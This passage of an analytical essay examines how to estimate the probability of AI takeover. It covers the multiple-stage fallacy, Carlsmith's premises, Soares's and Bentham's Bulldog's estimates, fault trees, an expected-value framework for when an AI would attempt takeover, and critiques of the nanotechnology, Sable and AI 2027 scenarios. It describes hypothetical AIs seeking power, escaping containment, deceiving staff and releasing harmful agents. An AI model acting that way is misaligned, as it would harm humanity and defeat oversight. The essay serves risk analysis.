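Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints Silver's reasoning about the last stage. Silver wrote that even if Trump got that far, the party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating him, because it could not rely on him to carry out its agenda and he was exceptionally unpopular with independent voters.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets put his chances at 75 percent. A 50 percent chance at each of the two remaining stages would have put them at 25 percent. Silver had counted on the party to stop Trump at the end, but after failing to stop him in four stages, it was probably less able to do so than Silver had supposed.

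Yudkowsky called this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The software engineer Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's three diagnoses:

- People forget that the probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. Even those who remember this rarely change their minds as much as they would if they actually saw those stages happen.
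- People treat a stage as necessary when the event could come about without it.
- People avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages.

If an event really has a 90 percent chance of happening and someone divides it into 24 parts, each part needs a probability of about 99.6 percent to give the right answer. Someone who assigns each part 95 percent because that sounds confident enough will get 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent.

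Silver later accepted that his number had been too low. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes his view that 10 or 15 percent would have been "entirely appropriate". If the right figure was 12 percent, and Trump's chance after four stages was 75 percent, his chance of passing those four was 0.12/0.75, or 16 percent. That is about 63 percent per stage, not far from Silver's 50. (The comparison is rough, because the markets also knew by how much Trump was winning.)

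A single surprising nomination cannot show that estimating in stages is a bad method. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, noted that the data had long favoured Trump and agreed with Silver that the error came partly from not building a real statistical model. On this account, Silver would have done better to use polling evidence to estimate each stage.

Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cronyics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman agreed that the fallacy exists but denied committing it. He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going right. He had also considered reviving the frozen body itself instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, and had given that route less than one chance in a thousand. He admitted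 that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row and fully take them in, which is a reason to trust such estimates less.

Kaufman's evidence for the method came from business. Companies often predict how many potential customers will buy something by estimating what share will get through each step towards a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall share. But a company can count how many customers it loses at each step, while someone estimating the chance of an AI takeover has no such counts. The business forecasts therefore only show that the method works when people have good numbers to put into it.

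The multiplication rule itself is not in doubt. For three events it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

and it holds whatever the events are. A forum commenter joked that people who forget this commit the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

### Steps that share a cause

A made-up example shows how much the conditional probabilities can matter. Suppose that a takeover requires six steps, and that there are two equally likely possibilities. Either the world's defences are weak and each step has a 90 percent chance of success, or they are strong and each step has a 10 percent chance. An assessor who doesn't know which is true will correctly say that each step, considered alone, has a 50 percent chance. If he multiplies these, he gets 1.6 percent. The right calculation is

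P(all six succeed) = ½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27,

which is 17 times as high.

The assessor failed to treat an early success as evidence that the defences are weak. After one success, the chance of a second is 82 percent. It rises to 89 percent for the third step and about 90 percent for each of the rest. Multiplying 50 percent by these five figures gives 27 percent, so estimating in stages works if each estimate takes the earlier successes into account. After four successes the defences are almost certainly weak, and the chance that the last two steps will both succeed is about 81 percent. Someone who still gave each of them 50 percent, as Silver's figures did for Trump, would put that chance at 25 percent.

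A shared cause instead lowers the chance of takeover if the six items are alternative routes, so that an AI needs only one of them to work. If the routes were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, at least one would succeed 98 percent of the time. With the shared cause, the figure falls to 73 percent, because strong defences might stop all six. People who expect a takeover because an AI would have many options therefore need to ask whether the same obstacle blocks most of them, and sceptics who rely on many checkpoints need to ask whether a single weakness would let an AI through most of those.

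### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) applied the staged method to the whole argument about AI takeover. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His argument concerns APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

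| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
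| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising the first five figures by no more than 12 percentage points each, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent, would be enough to double the product.

Only the fifth premise concerns whether AI systems that tried to take control would succeed. Carlsmith thought success was far from certain. A system that outperforms the best individual workers might still lose to the best human organisations, which would have AI tools of their own. A system skilled at hacking would face the cyber defences of its own time, not those of 2021. Early incidents might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. But an APS system need not be better than humans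 at everything, so his 40 percent is not an estimate of how a superintelligence would fare.

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, so in an appendix he restated the argument with fewer premises to check whether their number affected the result. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore called estimates based on his premises lower bounds. However, leaving out some routes guarantees a lower bound only if the probabilities along the remaining route are not too high. Carlsmith had a doubt about that too, because the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

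A forum writer later compared the probabilities that the report's reviewers had given its premises. For 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, reviewers who gave one a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. The writer warned that this deserved almost no trust as statistical evidence. Still, we would expect this pattern if people's general outlook affects all their answers, even to questions that look separate.

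### Soares on what has to go right

In 2022 Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turned the staged argument round. People had told him that his predictions seemed to need a long series of unlikely events. He replied that survival needs the long series, because humanity has to solve the technical problem of alignment, run its AI projects well and coordinate internationally, and a failure at any of these could be fatal. He put the chance of ruin above 90 percent within our lifetimes. If everything on such a list has to go right,

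P(ruin) = 1 − P(everything goes right).

For example, if avoiding ruin has five requirements, each with a 60 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is about 8 percent, and the chance of ruin is about 92 percent.

Soares anticipated the objection that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, by multiplying middling probabilities to make survival look unlikely. He agreed that the requirements were correlated, since they depended mainly on how competent humanity would be, and that the chance of survival was therefore higher than the product. However many problems he listed, he said, that chance could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. But he thought he was probably right, and cited the American government's response to COVID. By his account, the government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that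 states had bought.

This answers the charge, but it also means that Soares's confidence rests mostly on a single judgement about human competence and depends little on the length of the list. Readers who expect governments to respond well to a clear warning would have little reason to change their minds if they were shown more things that governments need to do.

A commenter noticed that Soares had treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, but had not listed this as a premise. His list supports the claim that humanity will probably end up with a dangerous AI. To conclude that such an AI would win, he still needs the outcome argument.

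### The dispute over 2.6 percent

In 2025 a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and gave misaligned AI a 2.6 percent chance of killing or disempowering everyone. He listed five things that might prevent it and gave each a probability on the assumption that the others had failed:

- People never build superintelligent agents (10 percent).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70 percent). He was thinking mainly of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer.
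- Better alignment methods solve the problem (70 percent).
- An AI does something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down (60 percent).
- Even a superintelligence could not defeat humanity (20 percent).

The chance that all five fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this estimate had all three of the faults Yudkowsky had described. Bentham's Bulldog had already answered that charge, saying that he had explicitly assumed the other safeguards failed and that his stages were less closely linked than Trump's. But he had also written that if one takes "the outside view on each step", many of the steps are quite uncertain. Harms thought this was just how people go wrong. He wrote that by the same method one could give humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence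 in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent sounds reasonable for a year one knows nothing about. That would imply a 63 percent chance of being killed within the century.

Harms also named routes that the five stages leave out. People might misuse an AI that obeys them, humanity might gradually lose its influence, or one rogue AI might hold everyone hostage even if most AIs were safe. Bentham's Bulldog had given a probability of about 8 percent to other ways AI might cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the omission of misuse is partly explained by what the 2.6 percent estimate was meant to cover.

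The conditional probabilities look most doubtful in the middle stages. If ordinary training had failed to make AI safe, that would suggest that alignment is hard and that better methods are less likely to solve it. If people had also failed with those methods, one might be less confident that they would recognise an alarming incident and act on it. If the chance of a technical solution were 50 percent instead of 70, and the chance of a shutdown 40 percent instead of 60, the total would rise from 2.6 to 6.5 percent. Harms gives reasons to think Bentham's Bulldog's numbers are too optimistic, but neither has data that would settle what the numbers should be.

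The two sides disagree much less about whether a superintelligence could win than their overall estimates suggest. Bentham's Bulldog calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he gives a misaligned superintelligence that nobody has shut down an 80 percent chance of being able to defeat humanity. His optimism comes almost entirely from the earlier stages, so his overall estimate of 2.6 percent is not evidence that AI is too weak to take over. He does not find that figure comforting, since it makes a misaligned superintelligence more likely to kill him than a car accident.

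### Combining "and" with "or"

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog each present a single chain of steps, while Soares stresses the number of ways to fail. Engineers who study accidents at nuclear power plants often need both kinds of reasoning, so they use a diagram called a fault tree. The accident goes at the top, and its possible causes branch out below. An AND gate means all the causes beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means one is enough.

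Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Six conditions joined by AND lead to the catastrophe:

1. Superintelligence of this kind is possible.
2. People create a "seed AI" able to start improving itself.
3. Containment fails.
4. People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
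5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

OR gates appear lower down. A seed AI could come from a new design or from an emulation of a whole human brain, among other possibilities. The emulation branch has its own AND gate, because someone must scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model. Barrett and Baum also include branches marked "other" to show that the list may be incomplete.

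They give no probabilities, but invented ones show why the gates matter. Suppose that three independent ways of building a seed AI have chances of 20, 20 and 10 percent. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.424.

If each of the other five conditions has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of the catastrophe is 0.424 × 0.7⁵, or about 7 percent. An assessor who thought of only one way to build a seed AI, and gave it a 20 percent chance, would get about 3 percent.

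Sometimes nobody knows whether an AND gate or an OR gate is right. If an AI has two safety measures, one may be enough to prevent disaster, or both may be necessary. Barrett and Baum mark such places "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. If each measure independently has a 30 percent chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 9 percent if both have to fail and 51 percent if one failure is enough. The two gates are easy to confuse, even for people who draw the trees. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on an AI's self-improvement fail or if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but they then restate this as requiring both failures.

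The tree also shows where the dispute about takeover lies. In Barrett and Baum's model, a superintelligence whose containment fails gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for being far enough ahead to dominate the world completely. No branch describes a superintelligence that escapes and then fails because of armies, rival states or a shortage of electricity. Barrett and Baum say they do not model protective measures that the rest of society takes outside the AI itself. An assessor who accepted the outcome argument would leave the tree as it is, but one who wanted to judge whether an escaped AI would win could add a branch after containment fails, with the requirements from the RAND study beneath it.

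### Easier takeovers need less ambition

Some of the most important dependence is between whether an AI would try to take over and whether it would succeed. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, identifies five things that affect whether an AI has reason to try: how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option, how much it would value having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it fears failure. If the AI weighs these as a rational gambler would, it attempts a takeover when

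p × S + (1 − p) × F > B.

Here p is the AI's chance of success, S is the value it places on success minus how much it dislikes what it must do to get there, F is the value of failure, and B is the value of the best peaceful option.

Suppose, for simplicity, that failure is worth nothing to the AI. It will then try only if S is greater than B/p. If it has a 99 percent chance of success, it needs to value success only about 1 percent more than peace. At 50 percent it has to value success twice as much as peace, and at 10 percent ten times as much.

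Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has made one. Carlsmith observes that this makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI. Even a 1 percent chance that a failed attempt would lead people to destroy the paperclip would make the plan much less appealing.

The number of available routes also affects an AI's motive to take over. Developers might train an AI to be strongly averse to lying or to killing people. If it had many ways to take over, it could probably find one that did not conflict with this aversion. But if it could succeed only by hacking data centres and deceiving their staff, a fairly crude aversion to hacking and deception might be enough to stop it from trying.

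These links affect the arithmetic. Suppose takeover is easy in half of possible worlds, so an AI there has a 90 percent chance of trying and a 90 percent chance of succeeding if it does. In the other half, both figures are 10 percent. Averaged across the two kinds of world, each figure is 50 percent. Multiplying these averages gives a 25 percent chance of takeover, but the right figure is 41 percent, because the AI is more likely to try in the worlds where it is more likely to succeed. This assumes the AI can judge its own chances fairly well. An overconfident AI might try too early and fail, which would give people a warning.

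In a comment on Carlsmith's essay the next day, Matthew Barnett objected that takeover can be easy without being worthwhile. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. War is wasteful and risky by comparison, and other AIs might fight to prevent it. In his view, making takeover easier doesn't necessarily make it more attractive, because its benefits over a peaceful compromise may shrink at the same time. He added that most people on Earth don't share his values either, and they haven't violently disempowered him.

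Barnett is right that an AI able to take over would not necessarily try. Even if p is 100 percent, the AI in the formula takes over only if S is greater than B, and a peaceful option that gave it nearly everything it wanted could be better than a victory with heavy losses. His evidence from human life is weaker, because no person or group has ever been able to seize the whole world at little risk. Carlsmith similarly wrote that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

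Another commenter replied that an AI might not need violence, because it could win people over to an ideology that led them to submit to it, or lobby politicians to permit industrial expansion that eventually made the Earth uninhabitable. Barnett acknowledged that his argument did not cover people voluntarily handing control to AIs over time. His objection therefore applies mainly to takeovers by force, where an AI has to spend resources on a fight and risk losing it.

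Carlsmith concludes that the usual case for expecting AIs to seek power depends very heavily on their being able to take over easily and in many ways. Someone who believes a superintelligence could do this needs to assume little about its goals, but someone who doubts it has to examine what a particular AI wants and what it could get peacefully. Evidence about practical obstacles can therefore affect how likely an AI is to attempt a takeover, as well as how likely it is to succeed. If better security cut an AI's chance of success from 99 percent to 50 percent, it would roughly halve the danger from an AI that tried anyway. It would remove the danger from an AI that valued victory only slightly more than peace, because that AI would no longer try.

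## What follows when a scenario is refuted

People who judge a takeover step by step usually take the steps from a scenario that a believer has written. This puts believers in a difficult position when the public asks how an AI would kill everyone. If they answer that nobody can know the methods of something smarter than us, sceptics take this as an article of faith. If they describe a method, such as an AI persuading a laboratory worker to make a dangerous protein, reasonable people propose remedies like regulating laboratories, keeping weapons off the internet and banning robot armies. Politicians might pass those measures and think the problem solved, but no security expert would call a complex system safe because someone had fixed the one or two weaknesses that had been discussed.

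Believers can add that the scenario is only an example, but short clips from interviews often leave that caveat out. Sceptics can also fairly object that they have had nothing to test if a believer offers a scenario as evidence, then calls it a mere example once somebody finds a flaw. Whether that objection applies depends on what the believer was using the scenario for.

### Illustration, proof and forecast

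A scenario offered as an illustration shows how the parts of an argument might fit together, so if a critic shows that one step would fail, the writer can usually replace that step without changing the argument. For example, if the AI in a story robs a bank that keeps its accounts offline, the writer can choose another bank. The flaw is more serious if every takeover would need the failed step, such as keeping the AI's computers running without human workers, because the writer could not replace it.

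A takeover scenario offered as a proof of possibility needs to show only one way that takeover could happen. Refuting the scenario removes that proof, but it does not show that takeover is impossible. Similarly, a mathematician who finds a mistake in her proof that a number is greater than 10 no longer knows that it is, but the number may still be well above 10.

A forecast is a claim that events will probably go a certain way, so a critic can refute it by showing that one necessary step is unlikely. This may not achieve much, because every added detail makes a story less probable, and a long, detailed forecast was already unlikely to come true exactly as written. The criticism matters more if it also applies to the many similar stories the forecaster could have told instead.

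People who doubt a forecast can still use it for planning. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on when human-level AI might arrive, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They recommend using AI forecasts similarly, to choose which situations to prepare for. If a critic proved that a forecast's dates were ten years too early, these planners would have reason to change their schedule, but they might still prepare for the same situations.

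### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

The best-known takeover scenario involves molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building machines atom by atom. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. The AI then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a microscopic factory. The factory builds "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. They spread around the world, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once.

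Yudkowsky called this scenario a "lower-bound model" of what a superintelligence could do, since he expected a real one to find something at least as good, so he was offering it as a proof of possibility. He also said that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes proteins fold into, and that he heard this question less often after AlphaFold 2. That is a fair warning against refuting a scenario too quickly, although predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing proteins that assemble themselves into a factory.

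The blogger titotal, who tested Stockfish at odds, is a physicist who simulates matter at very small scales. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) found that Yudkowsky coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but that scientists had tried to develop the technology behind it. In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build diamond-like structures by pressing atoms into place with a tiny tool. The group expected to be mass-producing complex structures by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030.

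Their theoretical work showed how hard the smallest step would be. They wanted a tool to carry two carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. Friction can't hold single atoms, so the tool has to form a chemical bond with them and then break it at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. In one set of simulations, a tool tipped with germanium failed to release the atoms four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. The group later reported that the germanium tool always worked, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if they touched, a serious problem for a factory that uses many of them.

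The experiments went worse. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised the idea and then agreed to test it, spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurred images of its surface. Without good images, nobody could tell whether an atom was in the right place. He had more success after switching to silicon, but the collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond. titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

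*Grey Goo Is Unlikely* also objects that controlling a reaction between single atoms takes a large, flexible molecule very much like an enzyme. If so, the machines would have to resemble living cells and might share many of their limits. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether such manufacturing is feasible or when anyone might develop it, but thought that the technology, if it existed, would make it much easier to produce new weapons quickly with very little industry.

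Daniel Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the slow progress of human scientists was irrelevant, and asked whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. He gave about an 80 percent chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle and 95 percent that one is possible in some material. He guessed a 50 percent chance of seeing "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing" and only 5 percent that it would be diamondoid. titotal put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible at 10 percent at most, but was also over 95 percent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria could exist. So they disagreed less about what physics allows than about how quickly an AI could build it.

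titotal thought that an AI employing people in laboratories could run experiments only at a human pace, and that to do without them it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build. Kokotajlo answered that people could carry out the AIs' instructions, and that a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants" might automate a laboratory in a year or two. titotal asked whether nobody in this nation would warn the rest of the world. He added that if the AIs could control people's minds so completely, they would hardly need nanotechnology.

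That last reply weakens Yudkowsky's scenario the most, because the scenario was supposed to explain how an AI with little more than an internet connection could defeat everyone. An AI that already commands a country has completed much of a takeover by other means. Nanotechnology would then no longer explain how a weak AI became strong, though it might still help the AI finish the takeover or manage without people afterwards.

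titotal wrote before AI could do much scientific work. He said that its main benefits to his own research were faster coding and help with bureaucratic applications, and anyone repeating his estimate now should expect AI to speed up the theory far more. But theory was not what stopped Moriarty. He was held up by the time it took to prepare a diamond surface and repair the tip of a microscope, and better reasoning shortens such work only if it finds a way to do less of it.

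### Changing the scenario

In November 2023 Yudkowsky commented on titotal's essay that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond atom by atom. The new phrase is also flawed, because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds (strong bonds in which atoms share electrons), including those that link the parts of every protein chain. Changing the name also didn't answer titotal's questions about how long the experiments would take.

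Yudkowsky and Soares make a better case, starting from biology, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Inside them, ribosomes build proteins by following genetic instructions. They argue that such machines are therefore possible, and that a good designer could improve on them because evolution is a poor designer. Evolution can only make small changes to what already exists, and each change has to be useful. That is why a nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs all the way down the neck and back up, making it about fifteen feet long.

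Moriarty's failure with diamond does not affect the argument from algae, which shows that tiny self-replicating machines can exist and suggests that better ones can too. But algae don't kill everyone, and they took a very long time to evolve. To use algae to prove that takeover is possible, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that an AI could design, test and release a deadly version before anyone stopped it.

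One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows how long this kind of progress can take. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, allowing 100 atoms for each bit. He knew this was possible because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit, but he couldn't tell from that when people would achieve it. Storage has improved enormously since then, yet the two-terabyte memory card in their example holds only one fifty-seventh of the information in Feynman's cube.

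Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be much quicker than humans because it could think at least 10,000 times faster, and they doubt that waiting for experiments would slow it much. A one-week experiment would seem to it to last almost 200 years. It could use that time to plan the next experiment extremely well, and might need far fewer experiments. But each one would still take a week, and the superintelligence's opponents would have that week too.

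Moving from diamond to biology was therefore legitimate, since the new scenario avoids the old one's worst flaw. The move becomes an evasion if the speaker remains as confident as before. If a scenario that survives criticism would make takeover more credible, one that fails must make it at least slightly less credible. Yudkowsky himself explained this rule in 2007 as "conservation of expected evidence". Someone who expects to be equally convinced whatever the critics find is not using the scenario as evidence.

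Kokotajlo came close to this position when he said that the failure of Yudkowsky's first guess about nanotechnology was "very little evidence" against what a million superintelligences could do. He pointed out that people in the 19th century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without knowing how to build an aeroplane. That is true, but they had seen birds fly, and the early predictions did not show when aeroplanes would arrive. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, which it did not.

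titotal did not claim more than he had shown. When a reader of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* objected that his evidence did not settle the wider disagreement, he replied that he had examined one method that Yudkowsky proposed and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

### Sable and *AI 2027*

In their *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares labeled the story of Sable more carefully, writing that it "isn't a prediction". They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose the story because it was plausible and easy to write. They set it in the near future only to avoid inventing decades of history. They expect the real future to be much stranger, and say a realistic story would seem less believable because it would be full of odd details.

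In the Sable story, according to The Argument, the AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, so people turn to the AI for cures. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how the makers of a 40-minute video version simplified the plot and made Sable more like today's models. An illustration can be changed in this way because it only needs to show readers how the general argument might play out, whereas a forecast with such changes would be a different forecast.

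*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, makes a much stronger claim. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes it as an attempt to predict the next few years in detail. The scenario leads to a decision near the end of 2027, after which humanity may or may not die out. Inference Magazine's reviewer recommends reading it either as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction that grew out of AI companies' culture. The reviewer took the forecast seriously partly because Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI in 2026 had been "shockingly accurate".

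Because *AI 2027* gives dates, critics could check the calculations behind them. In June 2025 titotal argued that *AI 2027* used a growth curve that would predict superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of the input data. Such a flaw can move the dates by years, but it has much less bearing on whether an AI would succeed in taking over once it existed. That depends on later parts of the scenario that critics have found harder to test.

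In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, Asterisk editor Clara Collier (2025) compares the two stories. She objects that Sable's victory depends on a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap from AI that is less capable than people to AI that is far more capable. By her count, the book gives this idea two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, several competing AIs become more capable and more eager for power over years, and people have many chances to catch them. Collier later wrote in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* that humanity fails in *AI 2027* for "pretty plausible, conditional, human reasons" and not because success was impossible.

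Collier's criticism is more serious than a complaint about the virus, because most versions of the Sable story might need a sudden leap. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on one, and some readers thought Sable's progress was no faster than current trends would produce. The supplement offers a version without a leap, in which AI gradually spreads through the economy and people patch each problem as it appears. Then, on an ordinary day, the world passes the point at which the AIs could push humanity aside if they worked together.

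This version answers Collier only by assuming instead that the AIs cooperate with one another and that years of experience with slightly weaker AIs leave people unprepared. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute the second assumption. They write that there is a wide range between being powerless and being able to conquer the world. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, for example, but it could not defeat humanity. They expect AIs to spend time in that range too, which would let people notice problems and correct them.

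Barnett and his co-authors, who run a company that aims to automate work, also call the book's method closer to theology than to science. Their main target is its theory of what AIs will want, which they say makes no testable predictions about current AI systems. A story cannot supply those predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book, and they invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story that ends well. They add that such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A reader who doubts that intelligence brings so much power will not accept the second criticism, so judging such a story still depends on the outcome argument.

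### How much five refutations should count

Probability theory can show how much a refuted scenario should change someone's mind. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a workable route to takeover exists. Critics then examine five scenarios and refute them all. If no workable route exists, assume that critics would always succeed in this. If one does exist, each scenario has some chance s of surviving their scrutiny, so the chance that all five fail is (1 − s)⁵. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a workable route exists is now

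P(route exists | all five refuted) = 0.5 × (1 − s)⁵ / [0.5 × (1 − s)⁵ + 0.5].

If s is 30 percent, the answer is about 14 percent, and the refutations should change your mind a great deal. If s is 2 percent, the answer is about 47 percent, and they should hardly affect your view. When s is 2 percent, critics would have to refute about 88 scenarios to bring the answer down to 14 percent.

The calculation assumes that once you know whether a workable route exists, the failure of one scenario doesn't change how likely the next is to fail. Real scenarios often share steps. If all five relied on the same kind of nanotechnology, one discovery in chemistry could refute them together, and the five refutations would count as one. With s at 30 percent, that would leave you at about 41 percent instead of 14. Sceptics who want to change people's minds should therefore refute scenarios that have little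 in common.

The result also depends on how reliable the critics are. If they missed the flaw in one out of ten unworkable scenarios, they would be a little less likely to refute all five, even in a world with no workable routes. With s at 30 percent, the final figure would be 22 percent. The chance s also depends on the critics, since it combines the chance that a scenario would work with the chance that they would recognise this. Anyone who dismissed Yudkowsky's scenario because computers could not predict how proteins fold rejected one step for a reason that later stopped being true.

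People who disagree about refuted scenarios are mostly disagreeing about how well the routes people can think of represent the routes that exist. A list of failures can't settle this by itself, because it looks the same whether or not there is an undiscovered route that works. If someone in 1890 had listed ways to destroy a city with a single bomb, a competent chemist could have refuted every item, because nobody yet knew about nuclear fission. Every proposal for travelling faster than light has also failed, but in that case there is probably no better one to find.

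The right value of s probably depends on the AI. An AI only somewhat more capable than people would have to rely mainly on methods people already understand, such as hacking, bribery and disease, so a good human list might include its best options. Refuting that list would be strong evidence against a takeover by that AI. A vastly more capable AI might use facts people haven't discovered (strong cognitive uncontainability), so the same refutations would be much weaker evidence.

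Believers who choose a low value of s should expect nearly every scenario they write to fail, and should not present any of them as likely to work. With s at 2 percent and a prior of 50 percent, the chance that at least one of the five scenarios survives is only about 5 percent. A low s means that failed scenarios count little against their belief, but also that they can expect little support from scenarios, so their confidence would have to come from the outcome argument.

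### What people miss when they read a list

The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge lists of causes that leave something out. In *Fault trees*, they showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each kind of problem would be the cause. The full diagram had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. On average, people assigned 7.8 percent of failures to the seventh branch.

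Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those failures belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen to about 47 percent to match the first group's answers. It rose only to 14 percent. People mostly spread the missing failures across the causes still shown.

Readers who find the RAND study's conclusions about three methods reassuring could easily make the same mistake and give too little thought to all the others. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure what the remaining category covers, or trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Such trust would be a particular danger with a list from a respected institution.

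Believers can mislead people by the opposite method, because spelling out what a category contains makes it seem more probable. This effect is central to the theory of probability judgment in Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994). In one of their experiments, people estimated on average that natural causes accounted for 58 percent of deaths in the United States. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 percent. Dividing unnatural deaths into accidents, homicides and others raised the total estimate from 32 to 53 percent.

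Experience offers limited protection against judging a possibility more likely when it is split into parts. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced staff at large international accounting firms judged a possibility more than twice as likely after the experimenters divided it into four equivalent parts. In a similar experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches were given the case of a missing person. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person was outside it.

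Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten or a hundred stories of ruin might be more convincing than one. These experiments suggest they are right about the effect on readers, even if the extra stories contain no new evidence. A hundred stories about governments detecting and stopping a rogue AI would probably make people more optimistic in the same way.

But a more detailed list can also bring people's estimates closer to the truth. Dividing natural causes of death into specific ones improved estimates of their share of American deaths, which was about 92 percent, while dividing unnatural causes worsened estimates of their share, which was about 8 percent. The experiments show that the form of a list can change people's minds, but not which form gives the right answer about AI. An assessor could estimate the probability of takeover twice, once from a list of routes to takeover and once from an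 equally detailed list of ways to prevent it. If the two estimates differ widely, much of the confidence in either one comes from the form of the list.

### A complete list that leaves the mechanisms open

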